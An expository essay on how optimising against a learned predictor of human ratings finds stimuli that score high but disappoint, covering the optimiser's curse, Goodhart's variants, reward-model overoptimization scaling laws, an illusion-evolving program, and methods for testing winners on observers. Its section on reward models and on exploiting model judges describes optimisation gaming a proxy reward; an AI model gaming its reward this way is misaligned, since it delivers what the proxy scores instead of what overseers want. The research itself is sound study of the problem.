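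Their Bayesian remedy removes the disappointment. The analyst states in advance how much true values are likely to vary, combines this with each estimate, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. In the example above, the analyst would report $0.9f$ instead of $f$, which lowers the winner's prediction to 3.47, the correct value on average. A predictor fitted by least squares to plenty of ratings already makes roughly this correction.

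But multiplying every prediction by 0.9 leaves their order unchanged, so the search returns the same stimulus. The order changes only when some predictions are less certain than others, and the laboratory then needs to know how uncertain each one is. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse*, a 2025 lecture, challenges the Bayesian remedy over where its probability distributions come from. The laboratory can estimate them from past errors for stimuli like those already rated, but it has to guess for a stimulus unlike any of these.

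The curse also affects reported results. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn that using a model to estimate the benefits of a policy learned from data gives estimates that are too optimistic. Their case study is the matching of refugees to places. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it reports the winning pattern's predicted rating as its expected rating.

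### One bad stimulus in 100,000

If one in 100,000 stimuli in the supply has $f = 6$ and $r = -2$, the predictor places it six standard deviations above the mean and observers place it two below. With everything else unchanged, adding these stimuli lowers the correlation over the whole supply from 0.9000 to 0.8997.

A test set of 1,000 stimuli has about a 1% chance of containing a bad one. If it does, the correlation falls only to about 0.87, much as it did when one bad pattern was added to the 400 held-out ones. The test set would need about 300,000 stimuli to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad stimulus, which would require 4.5 million ratings with 15 observers per stimulus.

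A search that scores enough stimuli will still find one, and will choose it because ordinary stimuli almost never reach $f = 6$. The table gives averages over many searches, each of which draws stimuli at random and keeps the one with the highest $f$.

| Stimuli scored | Chance of drawing a bad one | Average $f$ of the winner | Average $r$ of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.51 | 2.25 |
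| 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.27 | 2.87 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.06 | 2.95 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 5.41 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 6.00 | −2.00 |

As the number of stimuli scored grows, the average true rating rises, levels off and then collapses, while the average prediction keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, although no single search in the table declines gradually. Each search returns either a good stimulus or a terrible one, and scoring more stimuli makes a terrible one more likely.

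A directed search can reach the region of bad stimuli much faster than random draws, or miss it altogether. If $f$ rises steadily towards the bad stimuli, as it did in the contrast example, a genetic algorithm may need only a few dozen evaluations. If they lie on an isolated peak surrounded by low predictions, a search that takes small steps may never reach them. The figure of one in 100,000 applies to random draws and is a poor guide to the risk under a genetic algorithm.

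The bad stimuli also reverse the correlation between $f$ and $r$ at high values of $f$. About a quarter of the stimuli with $f$ above 4 are bad, and the correlation across all stimuli in that range is about −0.94. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a more general version of this result from a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, optimising the proxy does little harm. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are common enough that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy. The frequency of huge errors therefore matters more for a search than the size of typical errors.

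### Where the bad regions come from

Goodhart's law is the usual name for these failures. Its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is based on an observation Charles Goodhart made about economic policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

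**Regressional** Goodhart is the optimiser's curse again, because selecting for a high $f$ also selects for errors that raise $f$. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of the theory of agents, calls it apparently the easiest form to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule. Both can be right, as the numbers above show. The Bayesian correction removes the prediction's bias, but the chosen stimulus still has an $r$ of 3.47, whereas choosing by the true ratings would have found one at 3.85.

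**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which $f$ tracked $r$. The bad stimuli in the table are cases of it, and it has two versions. In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, the predictor is right within the training range, but different rules apply outside it. The contrast example is of this kind, since the illusion grew with contrast up to 0.5 and then weakened. In the second, model insufficiency, a single rule holds everywhere, but the predictor has learnt a simplified form of it. Suppose the true rating is $r = 2 + 5w - 4w^2$, where $w$ is ring width between 0 and 1, and the laboratory has ratings only for widths up to 0.25. A straight line fits those ratings with an error of at most about 0.03, which is far too small to notice in real ratings. At $w = 1$, the line predicts 6.0, but observers give a 3.

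The model's form matters a great deal in such cases. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted several models to 12 simulations of a computer network and used each to predict how many simultaneous senders would cause the network to start dropping data. This is a change in regime, because losses are low until the load exceeds capacity and then rise abruptly. On eight new network settings, the best of the standard statistical models missed the turning point by 2.125 steps on average. A language model's formula, written from general knowledge of networks and then fitted to the same 12 simulations, missed it by 0.5 steps on average. Because both were fitted to the same data, the difference came from what each assumed about network behavior between the simulated settings.

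Too few ratings make extrapolation almost unavoidable. The laboratory encodes a ring pattern as 12 numbers. Splitting the range of each number into just "low" and "high" gives 4,096 combinations, and the 1,600 training patterns leave at least 60% of them empty. Where training patterns are sparse, a flexible network may also fit the chance errors in a few ratings, and a search will favour the places where those errors made the ratings too high.

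A predictor can also rely on a cue that accompanies high ratings without causing them. In the earlier pattern, the greys caused the rotation, and the faint speckle was such a cue. If speckled training patterns usually have the right greys, choosing from existing patterns still works fairly well. But a mutation can add speckle without changing the greys, which raises $f$ but not $r$. This is **causal** Goodhart, in which someone intervenes to change the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions and treat evolution as selection. A genetic algorithm doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it selects among variants that its own mutations created.

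Observers may use a feature that the predictor lacks. If the network receives each pattern at reduced size, it cannot detect whether the fine edges are crisp, and people may need crisp edges to see any movement. This does no harm on the training data, because all the patterns came from the same drawing program and had crisp edges. During a search, mutations that blur the edges have no effect on $f$, so selection doesn't remove them. If blurring allows something that the predictor scores highly, selection will spread the blurring.

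**Adversarial** Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, such as a benchmark entrant who adds noise to raise a predicted quality score. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly apocryphal story of people breeding cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones. A genetic algorithm has no goal beyond maximising a number, so its search is not adversarial in this sense, even though researchers often call the images it finds adversarial.

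These categories overlap. The speckled pattern is a causal failure, and it is also an extremal one once the speckle is stronger than in any training pattern. The categories are still useful because their remedies differ. More accurate ratings reduce the regressional loss, but the predictor can still be wrong about crisp edges no matter how many observers rate the original patterns.

### Over-optimisation curves

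In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI published the first careful measurements of how the true score changes as a search continues. They worked with text rather than images, and their predictors were reward models, which estimate which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring the effect with human judges would have taken a very large number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them, and searched for answers that the proxies scored highly.

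One of their search methods was best-of-$n$, the random search from the table: generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the answer generator itself. To measure how far either had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has moved away from the original one. For best-of-$n$ it is

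$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Writing $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, they found that the gold score $R$ closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

where the constants depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The curve for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ with a score of $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ would double both the safe distance and the best achievable score. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it at $n$ = 60,000, where it held. That makes it a real prediction rather than a curve drawn through known points.

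Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more search. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely did better than chance. Of the two sizes of answer generator tested, the larger gained less from the search but did not exploit the proxy more. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same effect, so KL cannot be used to compare how hard two different methods have searched.

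Gao and colleagues also proved that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected gold score must keep rising with the proxy score. It fell, so such noise alone cannot explain the result. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart and treat $\beta$ as a measure of it. This reading is reasonable, but they did not test it separately. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and as the table shows, a smooth average can come from individual searches that each fail abruptly.

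Later research has explained the rising part of the curve and clarified the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the possible answers as having independent, normally distributed true scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that if a search stays within a KL divergence of $K$ and its proxy learnt from $M$ comparisons, the average gain in true score is at most

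$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The $K$ term accounts for the early rise in proportion to $d$. It can be checked against the first example: best-of-10,000 has a KL of 8.21, which gives a limit of 4.05 standard deviations, and the actual expected maximum is 3.85. The other term reflects the fact that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. In this model they carry no information about any other answer, so beyond some point further search has nothing left to gain.

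Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the best gold score reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, so the growth was very slow. Its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the data favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

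The proof bounds how much a search can gain, but it doesn't explain why the true score then falls. In the model, the true score of one answer carries no information about any other, so there is no pattern for a proxy to extrapolate wrongly. Real predictors generalise from rated stimuli to unrated ones, which makes them useful but also creates regions where their predictions are wrong.

Neither study showed people the optimised answers. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that human and synthetic judges may differ because two reward models can share errors. If the gold model shares a proxy's mistake, the gold score will stay high on an answer that people would dislike, and the experiment will miss the exploit. Aouad and colleagues also leave human preferences to future work. The general shape of the results is still credible, because image generators trained against preference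 scores also improve and then visibly deteriorate. But the fitted constants are not a sound basis for deciding how long to search against a predictor of human ratings.

### A case with laboratory measurements

Liu and colleagues tested a predictor of green fluorescent protein's brightness against existing laboratory measurements of the protein's variants, rather than against another model. The protein glows under suitable light, and its brightness depends on its amino acid sequence. The researchers trained the predictor on sequences close to the natural one, then searched a wider range. As the selected sequences moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

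Brightness doesn't depend on an observer's mood, the wording of a question or the other stimuli in the session, so none of these can explain the gap. This gap is an example of extremal Goodhart, since the predictor was fitted in one region and the search ended in another. Liu and colleagues give no units and few details of the predictor or the search, so the direction of the two curves is better evidence than the distance between them.

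In their main experiments, a system writes and refits its own predictors during a search, and normally keeps those that best identify the top few designs. One comparison instead kept those with the best rank correlation over all designs. The search then improved the starting design by 405% rather than 656% on a light-routing component, and by 5.8% rather than 6.0% on a network-control problem. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only three runs and results on the first task varied widely. But both results suggest that the predictor with the best overall ranking is not the best one to search with.

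## How to test the found stimuli on observers

An instrument can measure how brightly a protein glows, but a laboratory needs people to find out whether a ring pattern seems to rotate. It is easy to bias this test by accident. Someone who expects the search to have failed may pick its dullest patterns, and someone who hopes for new illusions may pick its most striking ones. A fair test could go as follows:

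1. Write down the selection rule and the planned analysis before anyone looks at the patterns. For example, run the search 20 times from different random starts, and from each run take the first pattern whose predicted rating passes 6.5.
2. Pair each of these with an ordinary held-out pattern whose predicted rating is as close as possible.
3. Add some patterns that earlier observers rated as very strong, and some blanks, such as plain grey discs.
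4. Recruit observers who did not supply the training ratings.
5. Hide the predicted ratings and the origin of each pattern from the observers, and from whoever runs the session.
6. Show the patterns in a new random order to each observer, at a fixed size and for a fixed time.
7. Repeat some trials without warning, to measure how reliable the answers are.
8. Report the results for every pattern that the rule selected.

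### Choosing the stimuli

The separate runs matter because the final population of a genetic algorithm consists of close relatives, so twenty patterns from one run may be little more than variants of a single pattern.

If the search reaches predicted ratings that no ordinary pattern has, the laboratory can compare the winners with the ordinary patterns that have the highest $f$. If observers rate those higher than the winners, the case against the predictor is even stronger, because it predicted higher ratings for the winners. The strong patterns and the blanks show whether the test itself works. If observers see no movement in famous illusions, something is wrong with the screen or the instructions. If they give grey discs an average of 2, a winner with 2.3 is close to the bottom of the scale as they use it.

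All of these patterns belong in the same session, because ratings depend on what else observers see. In *SCOOTER*, the study of altered photographs mentioned earlier, each observer rated 50 untouched and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The untouched photographs, all drawn from the same set, averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 when mixed with the output of four fairly obvious attacks, but only 0.59 and 0.72 when mixed with the output of two subtler ones. The subtler attacks probably made observers suspicious of all the photographs.

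Dujmović and colleagues measured how much the choice of stimuli can change a result. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five fooling images for each class. For ten of these classes, 100 people picked the image that looked most like its label and the one that looked least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets. Two new groups of 100 observers then chose among four labels for each image. The group that saw the most label-like images chose the network's label far more often than the 25% expected by chance, while the group that saw the least label-like images chose it less often than chance. Testing either set alone would have led to a confident but misleading conclusion about how people see such images.

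In another of their experiments, the first author looked through the candidate images and removed any that actually resembled their label. This makes sense for studying how people see unrecognisable images. But a laboratory testing its own search would want to know how often the search produces recognisable ones, and the resulting agreement cannot be used to estimate that.

### Choosing the observers

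Online observers are cheap and quick to recruit, but many fail basic checks. Of the 128 people recruited for the first *SCOOTER* study, only 74 finished and passed. Seventeen failed a colour-vision test, 16 misunderstood the task, five failed attention checks, and the rest never started or had technical trouble. Many of those who failed the colour test had never used the option "I don't see a digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind. Stricter filters after that changed the average ratings by only about 0.04 at most. A laboratory should not also screen out people who don't see the illusion being tested, because their ratings are evidence against the predictor.

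*SCOOTER* settled on 50 observers per attack. It repeatedly drew groups of 50 from its own data and found that the average rating for untouched photographs stayed within about 0.2 of its overall value. However, the pools contained only 61 to 74 people, so the groups overlapped heavily, and groups of 50 new observers would vary more.

Vision scientists often prefer fewer observers and many more trials per person. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) showed duck–rabbit images to 20 people, with 300 trials each, and discarded responses faster than 150 milliseconds or slower than five seconds. This design reveals each person's biases in detail and suits questions about how perception changes as a pattern changes. But 20 volunteers from one university are a narrow basis for predicting how people in general will rate something.

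### Rating scales and forced choice

An observer can rate each pattern from 1 to 7, or look at two patterns and pick the one that moves more. The second method, forced choice, is better at detecting small differences. In the simplest model of it, each look at a pattern gives an impression of movement that varies around the pattern's true strength with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the observer picks whichever impression is stronger. If the true strengths differ by $\Delta$, the observer picks the stronger pattern with probability

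$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.4$ scale points, a difference of 0.3 points is enough for a 70% preference. Twenty separate ratings would easily miss such a difference, since the interval around the average of 20 ratings in the first example was ±0.48.

But a preference doesn't show where either pattern lies on the scale. Observers might prefer an ordinary pattern rated 6.2 to a winner rated 5.9, but that winner would not exploit the predictor. Forced choice is also a poor measure of large differences, because gaps of two and four points both give a preference of almost 100% in this model. The laboratory therefore needs ratings to decide whether a winner is an exploiting stimulus. Forced choice is mainly useful for separating patterns with similar ratings.

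The more serious problem is that observers have to choose a pattern even when they would rather say "neither". Suppose that 30 of 40 observers see no movement in either pattern. Because they have to choose, 20 of those 30 pick the darker pattern and 10 pick the lighter. Of the remaining 10 observers, eight see movement in the darker pattern and two see it in the lighter. The darker pattern wins 28 to 12, although three-quarters of the observers saw nothing move. Adding a third option, "neither moves", would reveal this, as would trials that pair each pattern with a blank.

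### How the options changed apparent agreement

The dispute over Nguyen's fooling images is largely about this problem, because Zhou and Firestone's observers matched the network far more often when they chose between two labels than when they chose from all 48. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the 48-label version and found that none of its 335 observers matched the network on even half of the images. For at least three-quarters of the images, people's most common choice was a different label from the network's. The network's label ranked ninth or tenth on average among people's choices, and agreement was no better than chance on 21 of the 48 images.

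In their own first experiment, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance when the wrong labels shared visible features with the image. They later repeated the test with 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Agreement was again well above chance with random alternatives, but it fell below chance with similar ones. For these images, two networks chosen at random agreed over 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10%, so agreement between networks is poor evidence that people will agree too.

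The harder alternatives bias the result in the opposite direction. For the 20 images, 20 people first wrote down what they saw, and the experimenters used these responses to choose the incorrect answer options, so observers were bound to find some of them attractive. Neither random nor similar alternatives give the true rate of agreement, so it is best to report results for both.

In another experiment, observers compared three images of static that a network had labelled with over 99% confidence, and were asked to pick the one that contained a given object. They had to choose one, although "none of them" would have been a sensible answer. They did no better than chance overall or on any single image. Forced choice therefore doesn't always create agreement, but it does when the stimuli differ in some visible way that observers can use to guess.

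### One pair of images

Suppose the laboratory shows 40 observers the search's winner beside one ordinary image, and 28 of them prefer the ordinary one. That is 70%. The Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.70$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Most similar people would probably prefer the ordinary image, but the majority could be slim.

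The result is much weaker evidence about the predictor. Even a predictor that correlates at 0.9 with ratings will put about one in seven random pairs in the wrong order (assuming normal distributions), so a single reversal is not surprising. The ordinary image might also be unusually good. Asking 4,000 people would narrow the interval to about 69% to 71%, but the result would still apply only to these two images.

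To judge the search, the laboratory has to treat its pairs as a sample of the pairs it could have drawn, just as it treats its observers as a sample of people. Suppose it collects ratings and computes the average difference between each winner and its ordinary partner. If every observer judges every pair, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_o^2}{N_o} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{N_s} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N_o N_s}}$$

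for $N_o$ observers and $N_s$ pairs. Here $\sigma_o$ is how much the average difference varies between observers, $\sigma_s$ is how much it varies between pairs, and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining noise. With values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2:

| Observers | Pairs | Differences measured | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 1.02 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 0.23 |

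Using ten times as many observers hardly helps if there is only one pair. Testing 40 pairs on ten observers gives a far better answer than testing one pair on 400 observers, though both give 400 differences.

When observers see different subsets of the stimuli, a mixed-effects model can estimate the variation between observers and between images together, and *SCOOTER* used one. Simpler analyses tend to ignore one of the two. Dujmović and colleagues mostly averaged each observer's answers and tested the averages, so their significance tests generalise to new observers but not to new images. The opposite mistake is to treat every answer as if it came from a different person. In the first human experiment of *Visual Persuasion* (2026), which showed people images that researchers had optimised to sway AI models, 64 participants made 30 comparisons each. Those 1,920 judgements carry less information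 than single judgements from 1,920 people would.

If the difference between winners and ordinary patterns isn't significant, the laboratory can't conclude that they are equally good, because the test may have been too small. To claim equality, the laboratory should choose in advance the largest difference it would consider negligible, and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. *SCOOTER* set this margin at 0.2 points. All six attacks failed the test, although earlier papers had claimed that people couldn't see the alterations. The researchers later tried a seventh attack on 50 more observers, and it also failed.

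### Means, medians and split results

The mean and the median can lead to different conclusions about a search. Suppose 16 of 20 winning patterns are rated 1.5 and the other four are rated 6. The median is 1.5, and the mean is 2.4, although no pattern has a rating near 2.4. Dujmović and colleagues argue for the median in their data because a few easy images, such as the chain-link fence, raised the mean. The median is right for describing a typical image, but an engineer who needs only one good pattern would care most about the four successes, which the median does not reflect. It is therefore best to show all 20 ratings.

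Splits among observers are harder to interpret, and the repeated trials help here. The 70% preference above has two extreme explanations. Perhaps every observer has a 70% chance of choosing the ordinary image each time. An observer who sees the pair twice would then give the same answer with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

If observers choose the ordinary image over the winner 70% of the time, each observer may have a 70% chance of choosing it, or 70% of observers may always choose it while the rest always choose the winner. Showing each observer the same pair twice helps distinguish these cases. If the two answers agree about 58% of the time, one average describes everyone fairly well. If they agree nearly always, there are two kinds of observer. The repeat should swap the left and right images, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent.

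### A wrong predictor or a wrong formula

Fitness often includes terms besides the predicted rating. Suppose the laboratory also wants symmetrical patterns and maximises $F = f + 3s$, where $f$ is the predicted rating and the symmetry $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The winner has $f = 4.0$ and $s = 1.0$, for a fitness of 7.0. An ordinary pattern with $f = 6.0$ and $s = 0.2$ has a fitness of 6.6. Observers rate the winner 3.9 and the ordinary pattern 6.1.

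People clearly prefer the ordinary pattern, but the predictor was right about both. The problem is the weight of 3, so collecting more ratings to retrain the predictor would waste money. If observers had instead rated the winner 1.5, the predictor would have been wrong as well. The laboratory can tell these cases apart only if it saves $f$ separately from the total fitness and asks observers for the same kind of rating that the predictor was trained to predict. For example, if people find a pattern ugly, that doesn't show that a predictor of apparent movement was wrong about it.

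### Can another model replace the observers?

A full *SCOOTER* study of one attack costs about £215 ($293), while having a model rate the same images costs less than $5. *SCOOTER* therefore gave the task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images. The model received one image per request and had to return a single number on the observers' scale: −2 for definitely modified, −1 for probably modified, 0 for unsure, +1 for probably real and +2 for definitely real. Its written instructions followed those for the observers but left out the example pictures. It rated 2,966 untouched photographs and 6,924 altered ones, while the 346 human participants gave 34,600 ratings in total.

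| Attack | Altered images that GPT-4o rated below 0 | GPT-4o's mean rating | Observers' mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 89% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | 90% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | 95% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29% | +0.50 | −0.52 |

GPT-4o consistently detected the alterations for four of the six attacks. It failed on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to notice. Its average score there had the wrong sign, so a laboratory that relied on it would have concluded that AdvPP's images looked real, when people were mildly suspicious of them. Fifteen standard measures of similarity to the original photograph were worse substitutes for human raters. The best, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings of individual images.

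Newer models are much better at a similar task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models the same real and AI-generated faces that 1,667 adults had judged. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 92.8% of the time, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated faces but also called 22.7% of the real ones fake, whereas people were about equally accurate on both kinds. Across the 19 models, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers varied the practice examples, partly because the models' answers also vary between runs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that Gemini 3 Pro also beat the best of five human experts on questions about generated images, by about eight percentage points.

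Unlike ratings, these questions have correct answers. A model that notices flaws people miss detects flaws better than they do, which makes it a worse substitute for them. If observers think an image looks clean, its $r$ is high, even if a model can list many defects.

Models predict human judgements with mixed success. In *Local Brushstroke Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o had the smallest average error against expert scores of the three models tested, but its ranking of the strokes was almost unrelated to the experts' (a Kendall coefficient of 0.093). A model can get this result by giving everything a middling score, which would make it useless for picking out bad winners. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), a GPT model agreed with people on 60.9% of choices between two images and a Claude model on 54.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. The most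 favourable result is from *VLIC* (2025), a study of image compression in which Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the average preference between compressed images better than a single human rater did. But when two images were very similar, it sometimes changed its answer if the researchers reversed their order.

Illusions add another difficulty. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) notes that models often answer questions about them from memory of famous examples. A model might report that concentric rings rotate because it has read about such patterns, even when the new pattern it is shown looks still. Model judges are also predictors, so a search can exploit them, although the simple attacks in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) raised their scores only to a limited degree.

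None of these studies compared models with observers on stimuli that a search had found by maximising a predicted rating, so a laboratory that wants to substitute a model for observers should make that comparison itself. It could have people and the model rate the same 40 stimuli from the search, and correlate their ratings for those stimuli alone. If it included the blanks and the famous illusions, almost any model would seem to agree with people, because those are easy to tell apart. A model that passes could then screen later batches, while observers still rate the patterns that the laboratory intends to use or publish.

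## Experiments that showed optimised stimuli to observers

The most direct test of how search exploits a rating predictor would be to train a model on observers' ratings, optimise stimuli against it with a genetic algorithm, and have new observers rate the highest-scoring stimuli. A literature search found no such experiment on visual illusions, though research on faces, textures, visual discomfort, emotion or sound may contain one. The nearest published experiments each differ from this design in one way. EIGen evolved patterns against a network that was not trained on ratings, while ScoreDial used a predictor trained on ratings but searched with gradients instead of a genetic algorithm.

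Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried five neural network architectures that learnt a user's preferences among pictures, so that evolution could continue without the user. They wanted images similar to those the user had evolved by making the selections personally, and they report both successes and shortcomings.

### How EIGen scores a pattern

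*Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* describes EIGen, a program that evolves still patterns that should seem to move. Its predictor is based on PredNet, a neural network that predicts the next frame of a video. PredNet learnt from first-person footage of a trip to an amusement park, without any ratings. Earlier work found that it predicts rotation for the Rotating Snakes, a famous still image of coloured rings that seem to turn, but no motion for a version with swapped colours.

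To score a pattern, EIGen repeats it 20 times, which makes a video in which nothing moves, and PredNet predicts how the video continues. A perfect prediction would be the same pattern again. A standard method for measuring motion then compares the prediction with the pattern and returns a set of arrows, each showing how far and in which direction one point has shifted. A hand-made formula turns the arrows into a fitness:

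$$F = 0.7A + 0.3S, \qquad A = 1 - \frac{v_x^2 + v_y^2}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{m}{0.3}\,(1 - \min(v_n, 1))$$

$A$ measures how well the arrows agree in direction, where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the variances of their two components after every arrow is rescaled to length 1. $S$ measures strength, where $m$ is the average size of the first component and $v_n$ is the variance of the arrows' original lengths. EIGen discards arrows longer than 0.3, which tend to come from errors in the motion measurement, and gives a fitness of 0 to any pattern with fewer than 24 arrows.

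Under this formula, a pattern can have a high fitness because its arrows agree, even if PredNet predicts fairly weak motion. Perfectly aligned arrows reach a fitness of 0.8 when their average movement is only 0.1, a third of the permitted maximum. Even arrows that point in random directions get 0.75 for agreement, because they have $v_x = v_y = 0.5$.

The patterns come from CPPNs, the pattern-producing networks described earlier. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutates the networks in five groups of ten, and patterns compete only within their own group, which keeps the population varied. Every pattern consists of concentric bands with a repeating motif that alternates between clockwise and anticlockwise, much as in the Rotating Snakes. According to the researchers, this layout alone does not create apparent motion, for example when it is filled with random colours. The researchers stopped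 each run when fitness reached 0.8.

The researchers reached this formula by trial and error. Under earlier versions, PredNet predicted motion in some evolved images where neither the researchers nor the people they informally asked could see any. One image had few arrows, and others had many arrows with no clear direction. These are the study's clearest cases of a search exploiting predicted motion, although an informal poll on a few chosen examples doesn't show how common they were. After seeing these failures, the researchers revised the formula to require many large arrows that agreed with some neighbours and opposed others, so people's judgements did influence the fitness.

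### What 293 people saw

On 28 March 2025, 293 people recruited online judged ten images. Six were evolved images with a fitness above 0.8: two in greyscale with predicted rotation, two in greyscale with predicted radial motion (expanding or shrinking), and two in colour with predicted radial motion. The researchers used the first images to pass 0.8 rather than picking the best-looking ones. They added an evolved control image with no predicted motion and an evolved image that happened to resemble "medaka", an existing illusion. The last two images, the Rotating Snakes and the Fraser–Wilcox illusion (first described in 1979), were made by people.

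Observers reported whether each image seemed to move and, if so, the kind of motion and its strength on a scale up to 5. The researchers divided each person's ratings by that person's highest rating, then took the median for each image. The Rotating Snakes had a median of 1, the highest possible, and the Fraser–Wilcox illusion had 0.25. The two greyscale rotating images fell between them, followed by the greyscale radial images. Both colour images, the control and the medaka copy had a median of 0. The error bars were wide enough that the evolved images generally did not differ significantly from one another.

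Dividing by each person's highest rating removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also hides how strong the motion looked. Someone who rates the Rotating Snakes 5 and an evolved image 2 contributes a score of 0.4 for the evolved image, while someone who barely sees movement in anything and rates both 1 contributes a score of 1.

Observers were also split, which a median of 0 does not show. About a third of them saw some motion in most of the evolved images, including those in colour, and most saw some in the greyscale rotating ones. These shares may be too low, because the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into three equal bins and labelled the lowest "no motion". A score of 0.3 would therefore count as no motion, and so would the median score for the Fraser–Wilcox illusion.

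PredNet often predicted the wrong kind of motion. Observers who saw movement mostly reported rotation, even in images where PredNet had predicted expansion or shrinking. Only one of the four radial images gave most of these observers the predicted impression. Some people also described flickering, shaking or a ghost image beside the pattern, which the fitness formula does not measure.

### A shared mechanism or a poor predictor

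The researchers see the results as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and that perception partly reflects those predictions. On this account, people see a still pattern turn because it resembles things that usually precede motion, and PredNet wrongly predicts motion for the same reason. Their argument has four steps: find a human error, reproduce it in a model, use the model to find new errors, and check that people make those too. They add that EIGen often produces illusions that were already known. When they allowed only pure black and white, every run ended with a pattern similar to the medaka illusion.

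The control image supports part of this argument, because PredNet predicted no motion in it and observers reported none, while most saw some in the greyscale rotating images. The medaka copy also fits to some extent, since PredNet predicted extremely little motion in it and one of the researchers sees no movement in the original either. PredNet's output therefore seems to carry some information about what people see.

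All six optimised images had a fitness just above 0.8, yet their medians ranged from 0 to more than the Fraser–Wilcox illusion's 0.25. The fitness did not predict that the colour images would do so much worse. A simpler explanation is that EIGen produces patterns similar to known illusions, some of which produce illusory motion, and that its score poorly predicts which ones will. The survey can't rule this out because it had only one evolved control. A better comparison would be a set of patterns with the same bands, contrast and gradients but a low fitness. If people saw just as much motion in those, the layout would explain the effect and PredNet's predictions would have added nothing.

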